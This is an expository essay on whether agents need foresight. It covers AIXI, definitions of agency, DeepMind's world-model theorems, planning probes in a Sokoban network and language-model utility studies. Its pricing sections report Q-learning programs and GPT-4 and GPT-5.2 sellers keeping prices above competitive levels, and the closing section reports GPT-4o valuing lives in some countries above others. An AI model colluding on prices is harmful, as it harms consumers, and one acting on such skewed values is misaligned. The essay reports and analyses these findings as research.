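Theorists understand agents like Alexei fairly well. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions in the same way as everything else it observes. According to the paper, researchers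 have usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

### Five dollars or ten

Agents that predict their own actions can be unable to evaluate the alternatives, even in a trivial choice. Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, she assigns zero probability to taking the $5. The usual way to calculate what she would get by taking the $5 divides by that probability, which gives 0/0, an undefined result.

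An agent that reasons by logical proof can take $5 when it could have taken $10. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If the program proved this, it would take the $5. The second half of the statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

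Gilboa's puzzle about the woman at the window was similar, since she had to consider jumping while knowing that she wouldn't. If Emmy followed Levi and Spohn's advice not to assign probabilities to her own options, she would avoid dividing by zero, because she would no longer give taking the $5 a probability of zero. The advice would not help the program that searches for proofs, which uses no probabilities.

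A Q-learner avoids both problems. It tries each bill, learns values near 5 and 10, and then keeps taking the $10. Because it never predicts its own behaviour, such a prediction can't lead it to the wrong choice. People also take the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they don't know how to formalise the reasoning that leads real agents to do so. They object more to the standard theory of foresight than to foresight itself. But if agents succeed in a world where nobody can say what the textbook function would be, they don't need to be given one to succeed.

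### What definitions of an agent require

To find out whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do, Adlam and colleagues define an agent as something that builds a model of its world, uses the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably takes the action with the highest expected utility. In their example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus weighs the exercise against the chance of getting her books wet. To compare the options, she needs a copy of her model for each. Unknown quantum states can't be copied, so Adlam and colleagues conclude that a purely quantum system could not be an agent. Their definition requires foresight, but it requires autonomy only on the modest reading, because the process may be deterministic.

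Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose a similar definition in *Active Inference*. The paper is named after a theory from neurobiology in which an agent has beliefs about hidden states of the world and preferences about what it will observe, and acts to get the preferred observations while reducing its uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues count a system as an agent if its actions arise from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its world model, and have internal causes that an observer can trace. The model need not be accurate, so Savage's cook who wrongly believes that every egg is rotten could qualify. They treat autonomy as much the same as acting on one's own beliefs and desires instead of someone else's. An agent could be autonomous in that sense even if it only ever had one option.

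Both definitions require an agent to have foresight, but they leave open whether something that is not an agent could behave successfully.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The definition does not mention beliefs or models. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects the heating switch to the air conditioning. A thermostat that senses cold will keep calling for heat while the room gets colder. A Q-learner controlling the same switch would also cool the room at first, but it would earn less reward and learn to use the other setting. The Q-learner therefore counts as an agent under this definition, although it could not have predicted anything about the rewired house.

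The definition does not specify when the system has to adapt, so both the rats and a Q-learner would count as agents, although only the rats showed foresight. After learning to dislike their pellets, the rats pressed the lever less even though pressing had never brought a bad result, whereas a Q-learner changes its behaviour only after bad results.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure Kenton and colleagues use to find agents can give different answers about the same system, depending on whether the researcher's causal diagram has separate variables for the mechanisms that connect the other variables. The result for the thermostat also depends on what the researcher includes. Its engineer would have wired it differently if its switch had worked in reverse, so the researcher will find an agent if they include the engineer but not if they start with the finished thermostat.

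Other researchers define agency by how an observer can describe a system. In "Agents and Devices" (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues ask whether an observer predicts a system better by describing it as a device that turns inputs into outputs or as something that pursues a goal. This resembles List's test, since he credits a system with choices only if the best explanation requires them. Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues set a weaker condition in "A 'Good Regulator Theorem' for Embodied Agents" (2025). They show that an observer can interpret a system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs that it updates. An observer could therefore interpret a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees as believing that the room is cold.

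Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it belongs to the perspective and not to the system. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, they instead examine the system's mechanism and require that an agent's rules for processing information change with its own activity. Their lowest class contains systems that only react, such as "classical on/off thermostats", and their middle class contains systems with a memory but fixed rules, such as "Bang Bang" thermostats. Both kinds of thermostat switch fully on or off, so even a test of mechanism seems to depend partly on how one describes the mechanism.

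The table applies these tests to three systems. The language model is a network trained to continue text, like the ones behind chatbots.

| Test | Thermostat | Q-learner | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares represented consequences (Adlam and colleagues) | Fails | Fails, since it stores only values | Depends on its internal workings |
| Acts on traceable beliefs, desires and a world model (Wilson and colleagues) | Fails | Fails, since its values blend beliefs with desires | Uncertain, because the causes are hard to trace |
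| Would adapt if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Fails once built | Passes while it is learning | Passes if training continues; otherwise it may adapt when told of the change |
| A goal predicts it better than an input-output rule (Orseau and colleagues) | Fails | Passes if it reaches its goal from varied starting points | Depends on the task |
| An observer can credit it with beliefs (Virgo and colleagues) | Passes | Passes where it succeeds at regulation | Passes where it succeeds at regulation |
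| Its processing rules change with its own activity (Kagan and colleagues) | Fails | Passes while it is learning | Passes during training; disputable afterwards |

A language model is the hardest of the three to classify. If it is told that a switch is wired backwards, it may immediately recommend the opposite setting, as an agent with foresight would. It might do this because it has worked out what the switch now does, or because it has learned from its training text how people usually reply to such remarks. We can only determine which by experimenting on its internal workings.

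### Competence that requires a model

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind make the strongest case that success requires foresight. Both assume only that an agent performs well across a wide range of conditions, not that it has a model of the world, and then prove that an observer could extract such a model from its choices.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the earlier theorem, which concerns agents that keep doing well when someone changes their environment. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a lawn will be wet, and we want to know what it has learned about the sprinkler. We tell it that we will turn the sprinkler on with probability q, and otherwise cover the lawn so it stays dry. If the sprinkler, when on, wets the lawn with probability θ, the chance of a wet lawn is qθ, and a good agent bets on "wet" only when this is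 more than one half. If the agent switches from "dry" to "wet" when q reaches 0.625, θ must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

Richens and Everitt prove that an observer can use such switching points to work out the causal relations among all the variables that affect the agent's payoff, provided the agent chooses optimally after every change of this general kind. The result holds for almost all the decision problems they consider. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the observer can still recover an approximate model of these relations, which may omit weak causal links.

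An agent's model has to be causal because correlations fail when someone interferes. An agent that predicts storms from a barometer does well until somebody pushes the needle down by hand. To keep predicting well, it must respond differently to a low reading caused by low air pressure than to one caused by a push.

The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the relevant part of the world, such as bets and diagnoses. Richens and Everitt expected to extend it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims an extension to decisions that do. The proof also requires an agent that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, which is a demanding condition. A doctor who diagnoses well on her own ward, but badly on one where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, does not meet it.

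### Reading the model off the choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents whose actions do change the world. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- There are at least two actions, and the odds that an action leads from one state to another never change.
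- The agent accepts goals with several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and goals with alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer.
- For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Theories of artificial agents do not assume that an agent plans or has consistent preferences, and they place no conditions on how it was built or trained.

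The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky button that opens a door four times in five. The robot must push it ten times, and can commit itself either to the door opening at most r times or to it opening more than r times. An observer sets up the task so that the robot's action shows which result it has committed to.

If r is 7, there is a 68 per cent chance that the door will open more than seven times, so the best robot chooses "more". If r is 8, there is a 62 per cent chance that the door will open at most eight times, so the robot switches to "at most". From this switch alone, the observer can work out that the button succeeds between 74 and 84 per cent of the time. With a hundred pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide. By doing this for every state, action and result, the observer can reconstruct how the whole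 environment works.

A robot that sometimes makes the wrong choice blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the reconstructed probability is still at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability. For the sticky button, with P at 0.8, the largest possible errors are:

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Best possible agent (δ = 0) | Succeeds at least half as often (δ = 0.5) | Succeeds at least a tenth as often (δ = 0.9) |
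|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Long goals therefore reveal a lot about the environment even if the agent usually fails at them. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent with goals of 101 steps is 0.014. This is larger than the probability, so the agent's choices may not show that the event can happen.

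The proof requires an agent to perform well on only a small selection of goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues also recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

This result is stronger than earlier attempts to link success with models. Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970) is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way, which it could do by always taking the same action. Savage's theorem lets us attribute beliefs to an orderly agent, but those beliefs may be false, whereas the probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover are approximately the real ones.

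### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, and Richens and colleagues prove that no such theorem could cover them. If an agent's goals concern only the very next state, it can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. Suppose a robot has two buttons and always pushes the left one when it wants a door open at the next moment. That is the right choice whether the left button works 90 per cent of the time and the right one 80, or the left 20 and the right 10, so the robot only has to know which button is better.

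In other fields, much of the success achieved without foresight involves agents like this or agents with a single goal. A thermostat responds to the present temperature, and a meliorating pigeon responds to recent rewards. The Q-learning robot doesn't plan a route to its charger, and because the charger is its only goal, its stored numbers need not contain a map. The theorem is consistent with all of these cases.

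Suppose a programmer trains a separate Q-learner for every goal of up to a hundred steps and stores the results. Together, the learners give a good action for every such goal, so the theorem applies to the collection as a whole. The stored numbers must then jointly encode how the environment works, even though model-free learning produced them all.

That collection is a world model in a thin sense. It is like a filing cabinet with a card for every pair of towns, giving the first road to take from one to the other. A visitor could reconstruct much of the road map by following the cards, but the cabinet does not plan journeys. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

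Adlam and colleagues, who cite both theorems in support of their definition, answer that no realistic agent could rely on a lookup table, because it would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and aims. A system that handles unlisted combinations must instead encode how each feature affects the value of each action, for example that rain makes walking less attractive. This is a good reason to expect something more compact than a table, but a system could encode that effect of rain without being able to predict that books will get wet.

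What the theorem shows about foresight therefore depends on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many kinds of system, and even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model. If foresight requires only that someone could extract the odds from the agent's choices, the theorem shows that an agent needs foresight to succeed at many long and varied goals. If the agent itself must be able to work out what its options lead to, the theorem makes the need for foresight likely in complex environments but does not prove it.

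The theorem also implies nothing about autonomy. The agents in the proof follow a fixed rule that gives a single action for each history and goal, so they have open options on the modest reading at most. They do not choose their own goals, because the observer supplies them.

### Looking instead of predicting

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a robot can do without an internal model because "the world is its own best model". Rafiee and Sutton (2026) defend a related view in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. They cite Pengi, a 1987 program that behaved competently by linking perception directly to action, and Brooks's robots, which had no central representation of their surroundings. They argue that the world is far too large and changeable for any agent to capture, so the agent has to keep interacting with it and correcting itself.

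This is partly compatible with the theorem. Richens and colleagues consider environments whose odds never change, and require the agent to do well at a new goal on its first attempt. A robot that can learn its way around by trial and error does not have to meet that requirement. They acknowledge that an agent will need to keep learning wherever it can't first learn an adequate model. The disagreement is about how much interaction can help a robot that must succeed on its first attempt, perhaps because failure would destroy it.

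Rafiee and Sutton also deny that prediction is enough. A system that has observed thousands of traffic lights can predict that red will follow yellow, but may be unable to work out what to do when a light breaks. They agree with Richens and Everitt, whose agents need a model of what would happen if somebody intervened, not just of what usually comes next.

### Rational choice as a habit people learn

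Some theorists doubt that even humans act by weighing consequences. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people as something like language models. In their theory, a person takes in her situation and completes the pattern with behaviour that fits, in effect answering "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" On this view, the polite dinner guest who breaks the weak axiom takes the second-largest piece because that is what polite guests do, and he does not need to rank the pieces by preference.

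Rational choice is then one pattern among others. An investor who has to justify a purchase to a committee lists the options, estimates their returns and recommends the best, because her profession expects it. She chooses what to say at a funeral without listing any options. Leibo and colleagues define rationality as meeting a community's standards of reasoning and justification, and they expect these standards to vary. For instance, some academic disciplines prefer logical arguments and others prefer narratives.

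Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives, but claim that pattern completion explains these responses as well as utility does, and more simply. Economists have to specify people's tastes before their models can predict anything, while in this theory tastes develop through experience and culture. Leibo and colleagues make the same complaint about models of habit, in which the learner updates stored values, because the modeller still has to supply the rewards.

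It is doubtful that the language-model theory is simpler. A utility function over apples and pears needs a few numbers, whereas a language model needs an enormous network and a large share of a culture's writing. The economist has less to specify by hand, but the theory does not obviously assume less. If both theories explain the same behaviour equally well, we can't tell from that behaviour which one is right.

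If the theory is correct, explaining behaviour doesn't require maximising or fixed preferences, but it may still require foresight. Human writing contains a lot of information about the consequences of actions, and a person who can correctly complete the sentence "if I miss the last train" has in some sense predicted a consequence. If she could also achieve a wide range of new goals that take many steps, the theorem of Richens and colleagues would apply to her, because it holds for any process that produces such success.

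Some learned patterns seem to work even when the people who follow them do not foresee the consequences. Suppose a village has always boiled its water before drinking it, because that is what respectable households do. The custom prevents disease even if nobody in the village has heard of bacteria. It might have come from a forgotten person who worked out that it helped, or from selection, if villages with other customs shrank. The villagers behave rationally by the standard of success, but whether they do by Leibo and colleagues' standard depends on whether their reasons satisfy their neighbours.

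### A utility function for every rock

Leibo and colleagues object that economists have to supply utility functions from outside. A long-standing objection is that an economist can always find one that fits a system's behaviour. If the economist assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else, the system maximises utility. By this standard even a rock lying still maximises utility, so calling something a utility maximiser does not show whether it chooses or foresees anything.

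The objection works only if utility can depend on anything. Suppose a man pays $1 to swap an apple for a pear, then pays another $1 to swap it back. If he cares only about fruit and money, and prefers more money to less, no utility function fits his behaviour, because he has ended up with the same apple and $2 less. But if he may also care about the act of swapping, or value an apple at three o'clock differently from an apple at four, a utility function that fits is easy to find.

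To give content to the claim that something maximises utility, a theorist has to restrict the utility function before looking at the behaviour. She might let the function depend only on the state of the world, not on the agent's own movements, or require it to be simple enough to shorten the description of the behaviour. A rock fails the second condition, since "it stays where it is" is already as short as any description that mentions a goal. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the goals in advance. If the goal is to go to the kitchen and turn on the dishwasher, a rock fails to achieve it however its behaviour is described.

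*Crystal Healing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns from theorems about consistent agents, such as Savage's, to selection theorems, which concern the kinds of agent that training or competition tends to produce. It considers how utility maximisers might develop from systems that can't yet rank all their options. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also presents selection theorems, for agents that must make robust decisions under uncertainty.

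Because of the triviality objection, writing down a utility function for a pigeon doesn't prove that it has foresight, even if rational behaviour requires foresight. For the same reason, a case like the water tank doesn't refute the claim that rational behaviour requires foresight.

### Choosing on someone else's behalf

Economists also assume autonomy when they argue that free exchange leads to an efficient outcome, a use that has little to do with predicting behaviour. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics formalises this argument. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) points out that the theorem treats whoever makes a choice as the one whose welfare it affects, and treats everything else as a tool. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could make choices for people, so that the one choosing would no longer be the one whose welfare is affected.

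Suppose a woman lets a program choose her phone contract. It scores a cheap contract at 8 and a flexible one at 6, but to her the cheap one is worth 5 and the flexible one 9. The program has exact information about what each contract offers and always picks the one it scores higher, so she gets a contract worth 5 to her when she could have had one worth 9. Perrier measures the gap between the program's score and the woman's welfare by subtracting her welfare from the score, here 8 − 5 = 3. This makes sense only if both are on the same scale.

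Perrier's version of the theorem requires the market to account for gaps of this kind, along with other effects of AI systems' autonomy, such as manipulation. It also separates the ability to decide from having welfare. A program could negotiate shrewdly even if nothing were good or bad for it, and a being could have welfare without making economic decisions. Perrier adds that satisfying a desire someone else planted in a person is not as good for her as satisfying one she formed herself.

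The program that chose the phone contract is consistent, accurately predicts the results, and succeeds by its own measure. But its purchase is evidence only of what it was built to score highly, whereas a purchase by the woman, if she had chosen freely and known what she was getting, would have been some evidence that the contract made her better off.

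## Tests of trained AI systems

Researchers can rerun a trained program from exactly the same moment, give it a new partner, or change a number inside it and watch what happens. They cannot do these things to a rat or a shopper. If they rerun the program without changing anything, including any random numbers, it will take the same action every time, so it has open options only on the modest reading. Researchers can therefore learn more about foresight than about autonomy from experiments on trained systems.

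Cherep, Singh and Maes argue in *Position* (2026) that a system's score on a task is little evidence of how it decides. One of their examples is Raffin and colleagues' (2023) comparison of controllers for walking robots. Simple oscillators, which move the legs in a rhythm without sensors, were competitive with trained neural networks on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the networks did much worse, but the oscillators kept working. As with the rats and their pellets, an experimenter has to change something to find out how the system decides.

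### Two sellers learning by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put Q-learning programs in charge of prices in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 to make, and both set a new price every period. At the competitive price, about 1.473, neither firm could earn more that period by changing its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.925. With a thousand potential customers, their demand formula gives these profits per period:

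| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 223 | 223 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 337 | 337 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.66, firm 2 stays at 1.925 | 412 | 200 |

As in a prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by undercutting the other today, but both lose if both do it.

Each program has 15 prices to choose from and stores what both firms charged in the previous period, so it has 225 possible situations and 3,375 values to estimate. It starts with no information about customers or its rival. At first it picks prices at random, and over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues ran each pair until neither program's highest-estimated price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. In a typical setting this took 850,000 periods.

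The programs ended up earning between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

A program might charge high prices only because it has never learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues greatly reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits, and the gain fell to 16 per cent. About 12 percentage points of that could have come from the coarse list of prices. The gain was also small when the programs could not remember past prices. Both results suggest that the high prices depended on how each program would respond to the other.

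Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for one period. Its rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the first program's total profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude, which in economics means keeping prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts, not just charging high prices.

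If they are right, the programs learned to cooperate without foresight, where regret matchers would have defected. The programs' estimates for undercutting were low only because undercutting had led to low profits during training.

### Punishment or artefact?

Other economists suspected that the programs had merely learned badly. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that short-sighted programs price competitively if they also update their estimates for the prices they did not charge. High prices would then result from a failure to evaluate other prices, not from strategy. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) replied that those programs explored mechanically, and that programs exploring at random do learn to collude. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accepted that programs sometimes reach high prices even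 where collusion is impossible, and called these cases spurious. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin go further and attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration instead of sophistication.

The most thorough test so far is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off learning, and repeated the forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 98 per cent of pairs both prices later returned to their levels before the cut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, much as it had after the forced cut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier.

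To explain why prices return, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked at each pair as a whole. Once learning stops, the last two prices determine the next two, so each of the 225 possible price combinations always leads to the same next combination. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every combination eventually led to the same final prices. Such a pair goes back to its old prices after any disturbance, so its return after a price cut is not evidence of punishment.

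Calvano and colleagues noticed that almost every starting point led back to the same prices, but took this as a sign that the programs could resume cooperation. They also pointed out that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which one would not expect of a system drifting back to rest. This would be a good argument about a ball in a bowl, but it is weaker for programs whose last prices determine their next ones, because the path back can pass through any pair of prices, and because prices also fall after an increase.

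Training made prices return more often and more quickly after a disturbance. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the programs' tables with random numbers instead of training them, prices returned after 70 per cent of disturbances and took 14 periods, compared with 99 per cent and 5 periods for trained pairs. But the learned behaviour was specific to each pair. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, trained pairs averaged 0.67, and the average fell to 0.13 when the researchers matched programs from different pairs.

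The programs also did badly against an opponent that really would punish them. This opponent charged a high price until somebody undercut it, then switched permanently to the competitive price. Of the 2,048 programs, 77 per cent undercut it within four periods. They had no information about its rule, so this was not a mistake in reasoning, but it shows that they had not learned to avoid retaliation in general. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment strategies by hand in tables of the same size, so the format was not too simple to hold such strategies.

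A program could have earned 17.5 per cent more on average by planning its prices over many periods, even against its own partner. Like Calvano and colleagues, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-period price cut was usually unprofitable. With a thousand customers, a program gained about 35 at once and lost about 208 later. But after such a cut, the program goes straight back to its old rule, whereas a planner could exploit the partner's predictable response, for instance by undercutting again once the partner's price had recovered.

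This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that in about half of the sessions each program was playing a best response to the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier calculation considered only one-step changes from the programs' usual path. If so, both results can be right. Part of the gap may come from training, since they trained their programs for a fixed two million periods. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the possible gain from planning was still 10.4 per cent, though five pairs is a small sample.

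The two sellers can therefore earn high profits without foresight, but only if each keeps the same partner. A seller with foresight could have exploited its partner, which might have ended the high prices, so the pair may have done better because neither could plan.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning may matter little in real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that sellers widely use it to set prices. Few firms could sustain the hundreds of thousands of periods of trial and error it needs. A language model can start setting prices immediately because it has already learned a great deal about selling from its training text.

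Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave the same two-firm market to GPT-4. In each period, each firm's model received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions asked for high long-run profits and did not mention collusion, retaliation or the demand formula.

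Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, running 21 markets with each for 300 periods. One version included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability, and the other a remark that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Sellers given the profitability warning earned close to monopoly profits, while those given the remark about sales charged 1.69 on average, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a model that reasons at length before it answers. With the profitability warning, the average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

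The models already had the information in the remark about sales. When Fish and colleagues asked sellers with the other instructions whether charging less than the competitor usually increases sales, the sellers consistently answered yes. Unlike the Q-learners, they entered the market with some knowledge of what their actions would lead to. It is less clear that they kept prices high because they foresaw retaliation.

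Fish and colleagues found that sellers tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which they describe as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But the response was small. Under the profitability warning, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period. If the lower price lasted, their estimates imply an eventual cut of about 0.02. Under the remark about sales, the immediate response was only about 0.002.

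Undercutting could also be profitable. In some markets, one seller had the profitability warning and its rival had the remark about sales. The seller with the warning charged more, and its rival earned higher profits. If the first seller avoided price cuts because it expected them to reduce its profits, it seems to have been too pessimistic.

Another experiment fits poorly with a calculated fear of retaliation. Fish and colleagues told some sellers that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. This should have made a future price war less of a deterrent, but the average price hardly changed (1.685 with the instruction, 1.689 without it), and the sellers wrote about price wars more often in their notes. But Fish and colleagues did not tell the sellers how much better sooner was, so a patient seller would have had little reason to change its price.

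### Plans inside a network

The Q-learners in the pricing experiments store their values in a table, so anyone can check that it contains no predictions. Most modern systems are neural networks, in which millions of numbers jointly determine each action. A network trained by rewards alone, without being given a model of its world, is still trained by model-free learning, but it might learn to work out consequences for itself.

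In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

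Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would represent two facts about each square of the maze: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The network holds 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict these facts from a weighted sum of the numbers, and checked the predictions against what the player went on to do.

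The probes did far better than similar probes given only the visible board. A formula this simple could hardly have computed the player's future route, so the network must already have held the information. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from both ends, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked and found a longer one. When the player had to stand still for five moves at the start, the probes' predictions of its later route became more accurate, as expected if the network was still improving its plan.

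A network could hold such information without using it, so Bush and colleagues changed the plan directly. They designed mazes with a short route, which the player normally took, and a long one. At squares on the short route, they added the pattern that the probe classified as "never" to the network's numbers. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the right direction. They then counted how often the player solved the puzzle by the long route, and repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

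| Layer changed | Player walks the long way: probe's pattern | Player walks the long way: random pattern | Player pushes a box the long way: probe's pattern | Player pushes a box the long way: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for random patterns varied a lot between patterns, so the comparison for pushing boxes in the first layer is not strong. The other comparisons are hard to explain unless the network uses the information to decide where to go. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded route also changed, including squares they had not directly altered.

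Bush and colleagues show the network forming routes in puzzles unlike any in training, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appear or vanish during play. A sceptic could say that "never" works like a wall and that the player walks round it by habit, but the habit would have to cope with these unfamiliar puzzles too. The results resemble those of the test with the rats, which also responded correctly to a change before experiencing its results. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples of the network abandoning a bad route.

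The experiment shows that a system trained by a "model-free" method can still use predictions to make decisions. Nobody gave the network a model of Sokoban or rewarded it for predicting anything. But representing where the boxes will go helps a network solve more puzzles, so training on rewards can produce a network that does this, just as selection can produce animals that sense the weather. Model-free training is therefore not enough to show that a network succeeds without foresight.

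Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. Their main network had a grid of numbers that matched the squares of the maze, which made plans easier for the network to form and for the researchers to find.

The world-model theorems show that an observer can extract a model from a capable agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it. Interventions on a particular system can show that the system uses its model. They can also support one of List's conditions for free will, that an agent's intentions cause its actions, if the decoded plan counts as an intention. But they do not support his condition that the agent has real alternatives. The player took the long route because Bush and colleagues had put that route into the network,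 and would otherwise have taken the short one.

### Consistent answers

Economists have also given language models the consistency tests they use on shoppers. In "The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT" (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues asked an early version of ChatGPT's model to divide budgets at varying prices, 25 times in each of four areas: risky investments, payments now or later, sharing with another person, and food. The model's average Afriat index was above 0.99 in every area, higher than the average for people who took the same test.

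These results are dated because the model is several generations old, but the weakness Chen and colleagues found is still instructive. The model's choices became less consistent when the researchers expressed the prices differently, or offered a short list of options instead of letting it divide a budget freely. A shopper with settled preferences would make the same choice whether a sign reads "two apples per dollar" or "50 cents per apple".

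A program can also achieve a very high index more easily than one might expect. A model that always splits the budget equally will pass, like the shopper who copies her mother. A current reasoning model asked to divide $60 between apples and pears might recall a utility function from an economics textbook, solve the problem correctly, and report the answer. Its answers would be consistent because they all came from one formula, which would show that the model can solve economics problems but not that it wants either fruit.

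Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in "Utility Engineering", asked what language models prefer instead of how they shop. They presented pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and had the model pick one. They then fitted a score to each outcome. In their method, the chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average score, σ² measures how much that score varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x scores 1.0 and y scores 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 73 per cent of the time.

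The scores fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models were less likely to prefer x to y and y to z while also preferring z to x, and their score for a gamble was close to the average score of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models had developed coherent value systems, some of them disturbing. GPT-4o's answers, for example, implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others.

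Models sometimes pick whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. If a model picks the first option both times, the average is 50 per cent for each outcome, and the method treats the model as indifferent. They defend this by comparing the model to a person who takes the nearer of two equally good things. This is plausible when the two outcomes have similar scores. But a model that answered "the first one" to every question, without reading the outcomes, would also count as perfectly coherent, with the same score for everything. An explanation of the results therefore has to cover why many scores differ and why they are consistent with one another.

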